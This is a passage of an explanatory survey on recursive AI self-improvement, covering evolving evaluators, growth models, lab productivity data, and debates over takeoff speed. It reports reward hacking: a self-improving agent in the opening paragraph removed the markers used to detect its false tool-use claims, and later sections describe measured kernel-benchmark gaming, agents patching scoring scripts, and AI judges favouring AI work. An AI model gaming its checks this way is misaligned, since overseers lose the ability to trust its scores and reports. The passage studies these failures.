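In reward hacking, an agent exploits such a gap between the score and the goal. Zhang and colleagues encountered it when they asked DGM to reduce hallucination, because its agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they hadn't. One agent improved its score by removing the markers needed to detect these false claims. It could do this because the check depended on output from code that the agent could edit.

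Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking in AIDE² on a type of task that its search had never used. The agents had to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that perform the heavy calculations in AI models. While working, an agent could see how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a model and measured how much of the speed-up remained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster on its own but then crashed during training or lost more than half of its speed-up.

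| Agent | Reward-hacking rate | Cases out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Agent from step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 15 |

The final agent beat the human-built one by only three cases, which could easily be luck. The fall from 21 cases to 12 is harder to attribute to luck. But the measure counts outcomes regardless of the agent's intent, and a kernel can lose its speed-up in training for reasons other than reward hacking. An agent that never made a kernel faster would also have a reward-hacking rate of zero.

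AIDE² never rewarded its agents directly for avoiding reward hacking, but its hidden grading may have done so indirectly. About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, which agents can see while they work. A search that relied on the public score might have kept those rewrites, along with any habits that inflated that score. The final agent also reminds the model in every coding prompt that it will be scored on hidden data and should prefer general solutions.

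Srikanth and colleagues don't identify which rewrites reduced the hacking. One could test the effect of hidden grading by repeating the search with the public score and comparing the final agents.

Hiding the data doesn't necessarily protect the rest of the evaluation. In one AIDE² task, a single failed test case crashed the scoring script for every test case. The final agent included a patch for this bug. The patch was legitimate, but it also protected the agent's own grade, and an agent that can fix a scoring script may also be able to weaken one.

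### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

Some work has no test that a computer can simply run. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses AI evaluators to grade such work, and the evaluators evolve along with the agents. If an evaluator could change at any time, scores might rise only because it had become more lenient. Iacob and colleagues therefore divide the search into periods, each with four steps:

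1. One evaluator stays fixed for the whole period and grades every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with human judgments or other known answers.
3. At the end of the period, the rival with the highest anchor score takes over if it beats the current evaluator.
4. The search deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, and grades earlier agents again when it needs to.

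In coding, an evolving evaluator can supplement ordinary tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, Iacob and colleagues used an AI code reviewer alongside the tests. Their best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search based on HGM with a fixed evaluator. The percentages fit 112 attempts each, so the lead may be only eight successes, which could be luck.

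#### What ties the evaluator to the real goal?

For scientific papers, the anchor is a set of past decisions to accept or reject, which ties the AI reviewers to human judgment. The agents that write papers have no such anchor. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those by the baseline's writer. No human reviewer saw any of them, so we don't know whether the papers were better or just more appealing to AI reviewers.

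Adding a second AI judge may not settle the question. Chen and colleagues show that if the second judge shares a fraction λ of the first judge's bias, it will on average overstate the true gain by

λ × (bias in favour of the final agent − bias in favour of the initial agent)

Suppose the first judge favours confident writing, and the agents gain 10 points by sounding more confident without writing better papers. With λ = 0.6, their score from a second judge would still rise by 6 points. Choosing a second judge from another company doesn't guarantee a small λ. In a self-play study that Chen and colleagues cite, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted the same errors.

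The Red Queen Gödel Machine's results on mathematical proofs may include such an effect. Three AI graders gave the evolved prover an average of 4.33 out of 7, and a human-designed prover 4.07. One of the three graders had evolved in the same system as the prover. Without that grader, the evolved prover's average was 4.03, slightly below the human-designed prover's 4.08.

AI reviewers can also favour AI-written work. The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated the two groups about equally and agreed with 80% of the human decisions. It was also harsher than people, accepting about 32% of papers from a set in which they had accepted half. The correction assumes that the AI papers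 deserved rejection, so a reviewer would lose points for accepting a good one.

The anchor limits how much an evaluator can improve. A reviewer can learn to reproduce the anchor's decisions, including the mistaken ones, but if it judges a paper better than people did, that counts as an error against the anchor. Noise can also let a worse evaluator replace a better one. If each evaluator's measured score may be off by 3 points, the new one could be up to 6 points worse.

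### Does success in coding carry over to research judgment?

Researchers have to decide which questions are worth months of work and notice when a promising result is wrong. Coding benchmarks hardly measure these skills, because someone has already chosen the problem and written tests for the answer. Even if the DGM paper is right that better coders are better at modifying themselves, they won't necessarily choose better research projects.

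So far, skills have carried over best to tasks with a measurable result. AIDE²'s agents, for example, improved a weather model, but coding experience hardly helped DGM's agents improve a grader of mathematical proofs.

Producing work and judging it can draw on the same skills. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine's DeepSWE search, 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts of the program that the coder and the reviewer shared. This overlap is encouraging for code review, where both agents read code and use similar tools, but it is weaker evidence about research, where a good judge may need knowledge that never appears in the work.

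Srikanth and colleagues cite studies that compared research ideas from language models with those of human experts. Reviewers sometimes rated the models' ideas as more novel, but the advantage narrowed once researchers carried the ideas out. A loop that used the reviews as its score would therefore have overrated the models' ideas. Experimental results would provide a better score, but each cycle would then take at least as long as the experiments.

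## What would make the gains accelerate, and is AI research there yet?

A reliable score helps a search keep the right changes, but it doesn't make improvements easier to find. Progress accelerates only if each better system speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) calculate that AI does not yet help AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people and computers. They call the calculation very rough, and one plausible change to their figures reverses the result.

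### A growth model with two exponents

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research an AI system can do with a fixed amount of computing. Let E be the total research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling effort doubles the pace when λ = 1, but raises it only 1.52 times when λ = 0.6, because researchers who work at the same time repeat some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, doubling A cuts the growth rate by 29% if effort stays the same. Kremer's simple model of human technology is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0.

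Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same machines, so E rises in proportion to A, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Economists usually write the condition for acceleration as a ratio, λ/β > 1. The table shows one case with a ratio above 1 and one with a ratio below 1, both with β = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

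| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of twice the research effort on the pace | × 1.52 | × 1.32 |
| Effect of harder ideas on the pace | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 93% | 107% |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. In the faster case, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into 15 years. Software can't improve without limit, so the equation has to fail before that point, as Kremer's population equation did.

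The slower case is still recursive self-improvement, because each version does more research per hour than the one before. In a swap test, a later version would improve the same starting software faster than an earlier one. But each successor takes longer to produce, because the easy improvements have already been made.

### Where sharing enters the model

Sharing experience can raise λ by reducing duplicated work. A factory owner who doubles all the workers and machines can make at least twice as many goods. But doubling the inputs to research might not double its output, as Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, because two teams could do the same work, and a second copy of the same blueprint is nearly worthless.

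The earlier example of branches looking for 100 tools shows how large the effect could be. If the branches don't share, doubling them from 10 to 20 raises the number of different tools they find from about 40 to 64. If they share after every round, the number rises from about 47 to 85. That gives a λ of about 0.68 without sharing and 0.84 with it.

Sharing raises λ only if it helps more as the population grows. A method that saves each agent a tenth of its time, regardless of population size, raises θ but not λ. Progress is then faster at every stage, but each doubling still takes 93% or 107% as long as the last. The experiments with real agents can't show whether sharing helps more in larger populations, because Group-Evolving Agents shared experience between only two agents at a time and CORAL among four.

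Sharing helps less when something other than ideas limits research. Epoch AI warns that its simple equation leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which better software may not reduce by much. Suppose that AI research and experimental computing matter equally, so that effort is the square root of their product, and the computing stays fixed. The growth rate then depends on A^(λ/2 − β). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, instead of 7% less time as in the simple equation.

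OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Agents that share results can avoid repeating experiments, but someone still has to run the new ones. It is unclear how far extra thinking can replace experiments, since a study that tried to estimate this from changes in relative prices was inconclusive.

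Some steps also have to happen in sequence. An agent can't learn from a training run until the run has produced results, and having more agents waiting doesn't make the results arrive sooner.

### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

Researchers can estimate λ/β from history without measuring either exponent separately. When technology has grown at a steady rate, rising effort must have just offset rising difficulty. In the equation, that happens when

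λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

In 2020, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that research effort rose while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms, according to Sunehag's summary. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated λ/β at about 0.32, so research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year. Epoch AI repeated the analysis and got 0.25, which raises the required growth in effort to 4%.

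If AI research had a ratio that low, progress would slow down quickly when AI did the research on fixed hardware. But Sunehag points out that each improvement can take more computation but less human effort than the last. Progress then speeds up if human effort was the limiting factor and enough computers are available.

Software seems to have a higher λ/β than the wider economy. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

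Two standard errors either side of the estimated ratio give a range of 0.53 to 1.13, which includes both slowdown and acceleration. If β is 0.5, each doubling could take from 18% more time than the last to 4% less, with a central estimate of 6% more. A ratio slightly above 1 would therefore produce only a gentle acceleration at first.

Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning, and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The central estimates were all above 1, but none was statistically significant. Each relied on a single average rate of progress over several years, and measured research effort by the number of authors on relevant papers. Author counts miss unpublished work in companies and ideas borrowed from other fields. Two of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency for this model. The vision data, for example, measure how much computation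 it takes to train a network, whereas the model depends on how much research a finished system can do on the same computers.

Epoch AI concludes that software alone could produce accelerating growth, but that the evidence for this isn't strong. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson leaned further towards acceleration in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, arguing that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The two assessments are fairly close, since both depend on a ratio near 1 and on sparse data.

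Another weakness of all these estimates is that some past software gains may have depended on better hardware. Hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because faster computers let researchers try more complex ideas. If so, the same research effort would achieve less with hardware fixed.

### Losses and delays between one system and the next

In the simple equation, every improvement in software immediately increases research effort by the same proportion. A real laboratory has to test the improvement, combine it with others, train a new model and put that model to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds these steps and derives a "recursive reproduction number":

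R = χ · a / σ

Here a is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if none of the effect were lost. The fraction of the effect that survives is χ, and σ is the rate at which further improvements get harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

Suppose a = 3 and σ = 2. If half of each gain survives, R is 0.75, so an improvement worth 100 units leads to 75 units in the next cycle and 56 in the one after. If 80% survives, R is 1.2, and the same improvement leads to 120 and then 144. The AI is equally capable in both cases, but more of its work reaches the next system in the second.

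Removing people from the process won't necessarily reduce the losses. Burtsev explains that χ can be high when people check and integrate AI-generated research efficiently, and low in a fully autonomous system whose results fail evaluation or never reach the successor.

A delay τ between an improvement and its effect on research doesn't change whether R is above 1, but it limits how quickly the effect can grow. However many researchers work in parallel, the growth rate can't exceed

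ln R / τ

With R = 1.2, the extra progress takes at least 1.9 years to double if the delay is six months, and at least 3.8 years if the delay is a year. Methods that train a new model in every round are therefore at a disadvantage compared with scaffold changes, which agents can start using within hours.

The condition also helps separate fast progress from progress that feeds on itself. More money, staff and computers can speed up research without changing R. Feedback can also make a large difference below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R never exceeds 1, yet feedback shortens the wait for one capability milestone from 24 years to 21 and for another from 96 years to 74. He chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to predict dates. A system that has just crossed the threshold may look no different from one that is speeding up for ordinary reasons.

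In Burtsev's account, sharing does more than save duplicated work. It can also take laboratories past the threshold together when none would cross it alone. Suppose that two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, so improvements would fade in either one alone, and that each unit of improvement at one produces 0.4 units at the other. If both make an improvement worth 1 unit, each gets 0.7 units from its own work and 0.4 from the other's in the next cycle, for a total of 1.1.

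The same arithmetic could apply to populations of agents, but the 0.4 has to be a gain in the ability to do research, not just ordinary tasks, and it has to come on top of what the recipient would have found anyway. The effect may also be temporary. In Burtsev's main scenarios, improvements within one approach to AI eventually become so hard to find that R falls below 1 again, until a new method creates more room for improvement.

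### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback at leading AI companies. Their lead author works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They ask whether AI capabilities would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. The calculation has three steps:

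1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computation as it did a year earlier. Research staff and computing have also roughly tripled each year. By the same reasoning about steady growth as before, the return to research is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
2. Across past models, multiplying training computation by 2.7 raised the index by about 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that an equal gain in efficiency has the same effect, so one point takes an efficiency gain of about 1/6.5, or 15%.
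3. With a return of 1, research effort has to rise by 15% each time efficiency rises by 15%, or progress slows down. For progress to accelerate, a model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research effort by more than 15%.

The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

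ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, research effort would have had to grow about 12-fold.

#### How sensitive is the result?

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from a survey of staff about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. The calculation also treats a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in total research effort, but research needs computers as well as people. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. If that is right, making staff four times as productive would raise total research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or 3% per point.

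However, the 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Repeating their calculation with each one gives:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

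The 9% would be enough with the highest estimate, but the feedback would still fall short if staff are only twice as productive. So the conclusion holds for most, but not all, combinations of the published figures.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may contribute more per point than the earlier ones. If AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the rate over the last four would be 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

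It would be better to give comparable researchers successive models and measure how much more they achieve with each. Weco AI's ignition test did something similar for agents that improve other agents, and the result was inconclusive. Companies could also publish how much they spend on running models for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this.

#### Acceleration could be narrow or brief

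AI may speed up some parts of research far more than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation needed to train a model. If AI makes one of them 1,000 times more efficient and can't improve the other, the total computation only falls by about half. Progress would look dramatic for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check.

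The loop also needs only the abilities that help AI find better algorithms, so a system could become much better at improving code and training methods without improving as quickly at work that is hard to score. This progress might also help in other fields, for example if the system discovered how to learn from far fewer examples, but the equations don't guarantee it.

Progress can also accelerate for reasons outside this loop. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year by November 2026, and had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Cunningham and colleagues deliberately test a stricter condition than the industry faces, holding computing fixed to isolate what AI contributes to its own improvement.

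### What the laboratories report

Cunningham and colleagues list several measures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published of how much AI contributes to their research. All of these figures are self-reported:

| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8-fold, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often Claude makes a better research decision than a person | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 |
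| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of how much more productive Claude makes them | About 4-fold, in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used to run coding models | 100-fold in the six months before July 2026 |

Three of the figures show rapid growth, but none of the four directly measures how much faster AI improves. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, particularly if AI writes longer programs or does work that nobody would have bothered with before. The significance of the 100-fold rise depends heavily on the starting share, which could have grown from 0.01% of OpenAI's research computing to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%.

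Cunningham and colleagues report that, in the companies' own tests, the models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

Automating part of the work may also speed up research less than expected. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go only 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as fast.

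In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had saved researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this contribution. Saving time on one project also doesn't show how much faster a whole research programme moves.

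These measurements may already be out of date. By November 2026, Epoch AI was testing two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work.

### Can agents do open-ended research?

Most tests of AI research give the agent a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could also decide what to try and recognise when they had an answer. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

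For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and GPU credits for experiments. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and request reviews from several AI tools. The agents did all the engineering. They also reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on technical errors.

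The papers were poor. The original authors scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They found a few minor results interesting and noted that the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But the agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it.

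The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both papers deserved rejection, so the test can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. The result is limited evidence that AI is already better at judging research than at doing it.

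Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes a fault in the first scaffold a less likely explanation. But the sample is only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues have released many of the reviews and records so that others can check their judgment.

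Because of these failures, better engineering alone may not keep raising research effort in the growth model. If agents share a habit of giving up too early, a thousand of them may abandon the same ideas, which would keep λ low. Sharing notes could make this worse, because other agents may believe that a weak experiment had settled the question.

How much this would slow AI development depends on how often progress requires open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended and how much consists of improving a clear score. Agents that can't choose good questions could still automate a large part of the work on improving scores. Research would then speed up until choosing questions, which people would still have to do, became the bottleneck.

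## What does the evidence imply for takeoff speed?

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Arguments about it usually concern both whether the change would take days, years or decades and whether one developer would pull far ahead of the others. These questions are separate. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, thinks growth could become extremely fast without any single project controlling it.

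### Returns to intelligence or many shared innovations?

Hanson debated these questions in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could "FOOM", meaning that it would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours, and could soon deliver advances that would take people decades. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes this definition from the book of the debate.

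Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which the reaction grows once each splitting atom causes more than one other to split on average. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks how much further improvement a system gets when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. His main evidence is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's within several million years, with no sign that each gain required more selection pressure than the last. Natural selection also didn't become more intelligent during that time, whereas an AI redesigning itself would.

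On this view, sharing tools matters less than improving the improver, and later improvers should beat earlier ones by growing margins. Evolved improvers have sometimes beaten the originals, but the results don't show the margins growing. In the long Hyperagents run, 150 more iterations added almost nothing. That experiment kept the model fixed, so it didn't test the deeper redesign that Yudkowsky has in mind.

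Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small innovations that spread through trade and imitation, so one project would have to out-invent everybody else combined to take over. He also argued that AI systems able to share parts would beat systems that couldn't. Yudkowsky doubted that differently designed systems could easily exchange what they had learned.

Experience-sharing agents fit Hanson's account of how progress happens, since the best agent in Group-Evolving Agents (GEA) combined modest tools from several parents, and its scaffold also helped other companies' models. Yudkowsky's doubt still applies to the model itself, because averaging weight changes works only between copies of one network. Each of these populations belonged to a single research team, so the experiments don't test Hanson's claim that no team could outgrow the rest of the world.

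Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson has changed sides. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go and within three days surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky wrote that events had gone further in his direction than he had expected, because a simple general method had surpassed a vast amount of human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he had imagined an economy of emulated human brains that doubles every month or so and spreads the gains across many competing firms. He argued again in 2023 that a local explosion would require several unlikely things at once, including an unusually powerful method of self-improvement that owners and rivals failed to notice.

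### Continuous progress can still be fast

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, defended a position between these two in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it, and that one will already have sped up progress. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, several times the usual rate.

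Christiano's view predicts that weak and unreliable self-improving agents will come long before powerful ones, which is what has happened. The Darwin Gödel Machine, GEA and AIDE² all produced useful improvements without transforming AI research. But we can't infer from this gradual progress how quickly the next steps will follow.

Christiano now expects much faster AI gains soon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff who warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In lectures that November, he predicted the faster gains within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026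 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano also told Patel there was a reasonable chance of AI much better than people at almost everything within a year.

That forecast is hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff as he defined it in 2018. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double it in four years. If such an AI arrived within a year and output doubled soon afterwards, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. The takeoff could still be slow by his definition if factories, regulation and supply chains delayed the economic effects long enough.

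In a 2023 report, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. That model included growing investment in chips, but his later work concentrates on software. In a 2025 report with Tom Houlden, he gave roughly a 60% chance that a software-driven explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time.

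Under Davidson's argument, a better scaffold or a shared lesson would count as software progress, and laboratories would put it to use almost immediately. Agents have made such gains on fixed hardware, but the experiments are too short and too noisy to show whether the gains would outpace the rising difficulty of finding more.

The kind of gain also matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the research output per unit of computing on those tasks. Gains in efficiency alone eventually stall, because the tasks AI still can't do limit overall progress. Some scaffold changes, such as the much shorter prompts in AIDE², mainly add efficiency. A scaffold that stopped agents from abandoning good research ideas too early would add capability, but Kirgis and colleagues' two failed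 papers suggest that agents still lack one.

### How long does one cycle take?

In the simple growth equation, doubling times can shrink without limit, so progress becomes infinite on a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Ord also highlights the *generation time* (how long an improvement takes to go once around the loop) and growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

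For example, suppose that the first cycle makes a system 10% better at research, and that the percentage gain doubles every cycle, to 20%, 40%, 80% and 160%. After five cycles, the system is 8.6 times as good:

1.1 × 1.2 × 1.4 × 1.8 × 2.6 = 8.6

If each cycle takes four hours, about the time the Darwin Gödel Machine needed to make and test an agent, the rise takes 20 hours. If each cycle needs a three-month training run, the rise takes 15 months. Growth is faster than exponential in both cases, but only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date.

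The case for a very fast takeoff is that the slow steps may be avoidable. A laboratory can copy a new scaffold to every agent it runs within minutes. It can also keep improving an existing model with further training instead of starting from scratch. If agents also learned to choose good research questions, people would no longer have to be involved, and only the speed of experiments would limit progress.

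The case for a slower takeoff is that the fastest cycles of self-improvement seem to have the least room for further gains. Gains from improving scaffolds often shrink until a better model raises the limit, and training a better model takes months. Progress might therefore come in bursts, with scaffolds improving quickly after each new model and then slowly until the next.

### Why a rise from 20% to 71% is not a takeoff rate

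GEA raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 71.0%, but this doesn't measure how fast self-improving agents advance, because there is no single natural way to express a change in pass rate as a growth rate. The number of solved tasks rose 3.6-fold, the number of failures fell by 64%, and the odds of solving a task rose nearly tenfold. None of these figures can be converted into how much more research the same computers can do, which is the quantity a takeoff model requires. GEA also could not gain another 51 points on this benchmark, because only 29 remain.

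The run doesn't establish a rate of improvement in calendar time either. It lasted 30 rounds, and the number of rounds per week depends on how many computers one rents. Because GEA finished about level with human-written scaffolds, the rise measures how quickly an agent caught up with known engineering, helped by a mid-run change of model, rather than how quickly it surpassed that engineering.

Even a clean 51-point gain would measure improvement in the agent, not in the process that produces better agents. To estimate a takeoff rate, researchers would have to measure how much faster each generation produces the next with the same amount of computing, and how long each generation takes.

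### Would one developer pull ahead?

Improvements to scaffolds spread easily because they consist of code and text that any developer can read. Many of the projects in earlier sections published their methods, and several evolved scaffolds also worked with other models. Public code can help every developer even if nobody meant it as a contribution to AI. Sunehag notes that model developers train on a selection of it, and that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits (saved code changes) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Rival developers also hire each other's staff, and some may steal what they can't copy legally.

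A leader that keeps its discoveries secret may also slow itself down. Earlier, two laboratories in Burtsev's model each turned 1 unit of improvement into 0.7 units of their own and 0.4 for the other. Suppose one of them stops sharing but still learns from its rival:

| Cycle | Both share: gain at each | One withholds: its own gain | Its rival's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
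| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.05 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

The secretive laboratory gets ahead of its rival, but by the second cycle it gains less than it would have with sharing, because the rival has less and less to teach it. The result reverses if the secretive laboratory can sustain the loop alone. For example, if each unit of improvement led to 1.1 more units without the rival's help, the laboratory could stop sharing and keep accelerating.

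The case for concentration is strongest if the most useful experience comes from deployment. A company whose agents do more jobs collects more logs of what works. If it can train on those logs, its agents improve, which brings in more customers and more logs. Published scaffolds wouldn't help a rival much, since the rival would lack both the logs and the model trained on them.

Private sharing could also increase the advantage of having more agents. In the earlier example of branches looking for tools, λ was about 0.68 without sharing and about 0.84 with it. If those figures held for larger populations, a company with ten times as many agents as its rival would do 4.8 times as much useful research when neither shared internally, and 6.9 times as much when both did.

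Faster progress also makes any lead more valuable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Edwards and Emberson that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, those four months would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, but add that capabilities may spread quickly enough to preserve the balance of power.

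Scaffolds transfer between models, which is evidence for the distributed outcome, but this evidence covers only the easiest part of the system to copy. No experiment so far has compared a public pool of experience with a private one that grows through deployment.

### Forecasts and disputes in late 2026

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that fits years of advances into months or less, and conclude that the preliminary evidence suggests one is possible. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Davidson and Clune. They published their paper on 28 September 2026, and Olson (2026) reported on it for Axios the same day in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

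Their main quantitative argument uses the ratio λ/β, which they call *r*. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all AI research, *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This result depends on all three conditions, and the estimates of *r* are very uncertain. The better data, from Stockfish, gave a ratio below 1.

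Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on experimental computing is mixed, and that there is little direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop. They say AI has not yet made research productive enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

#### METR's estimate and the new forecasts

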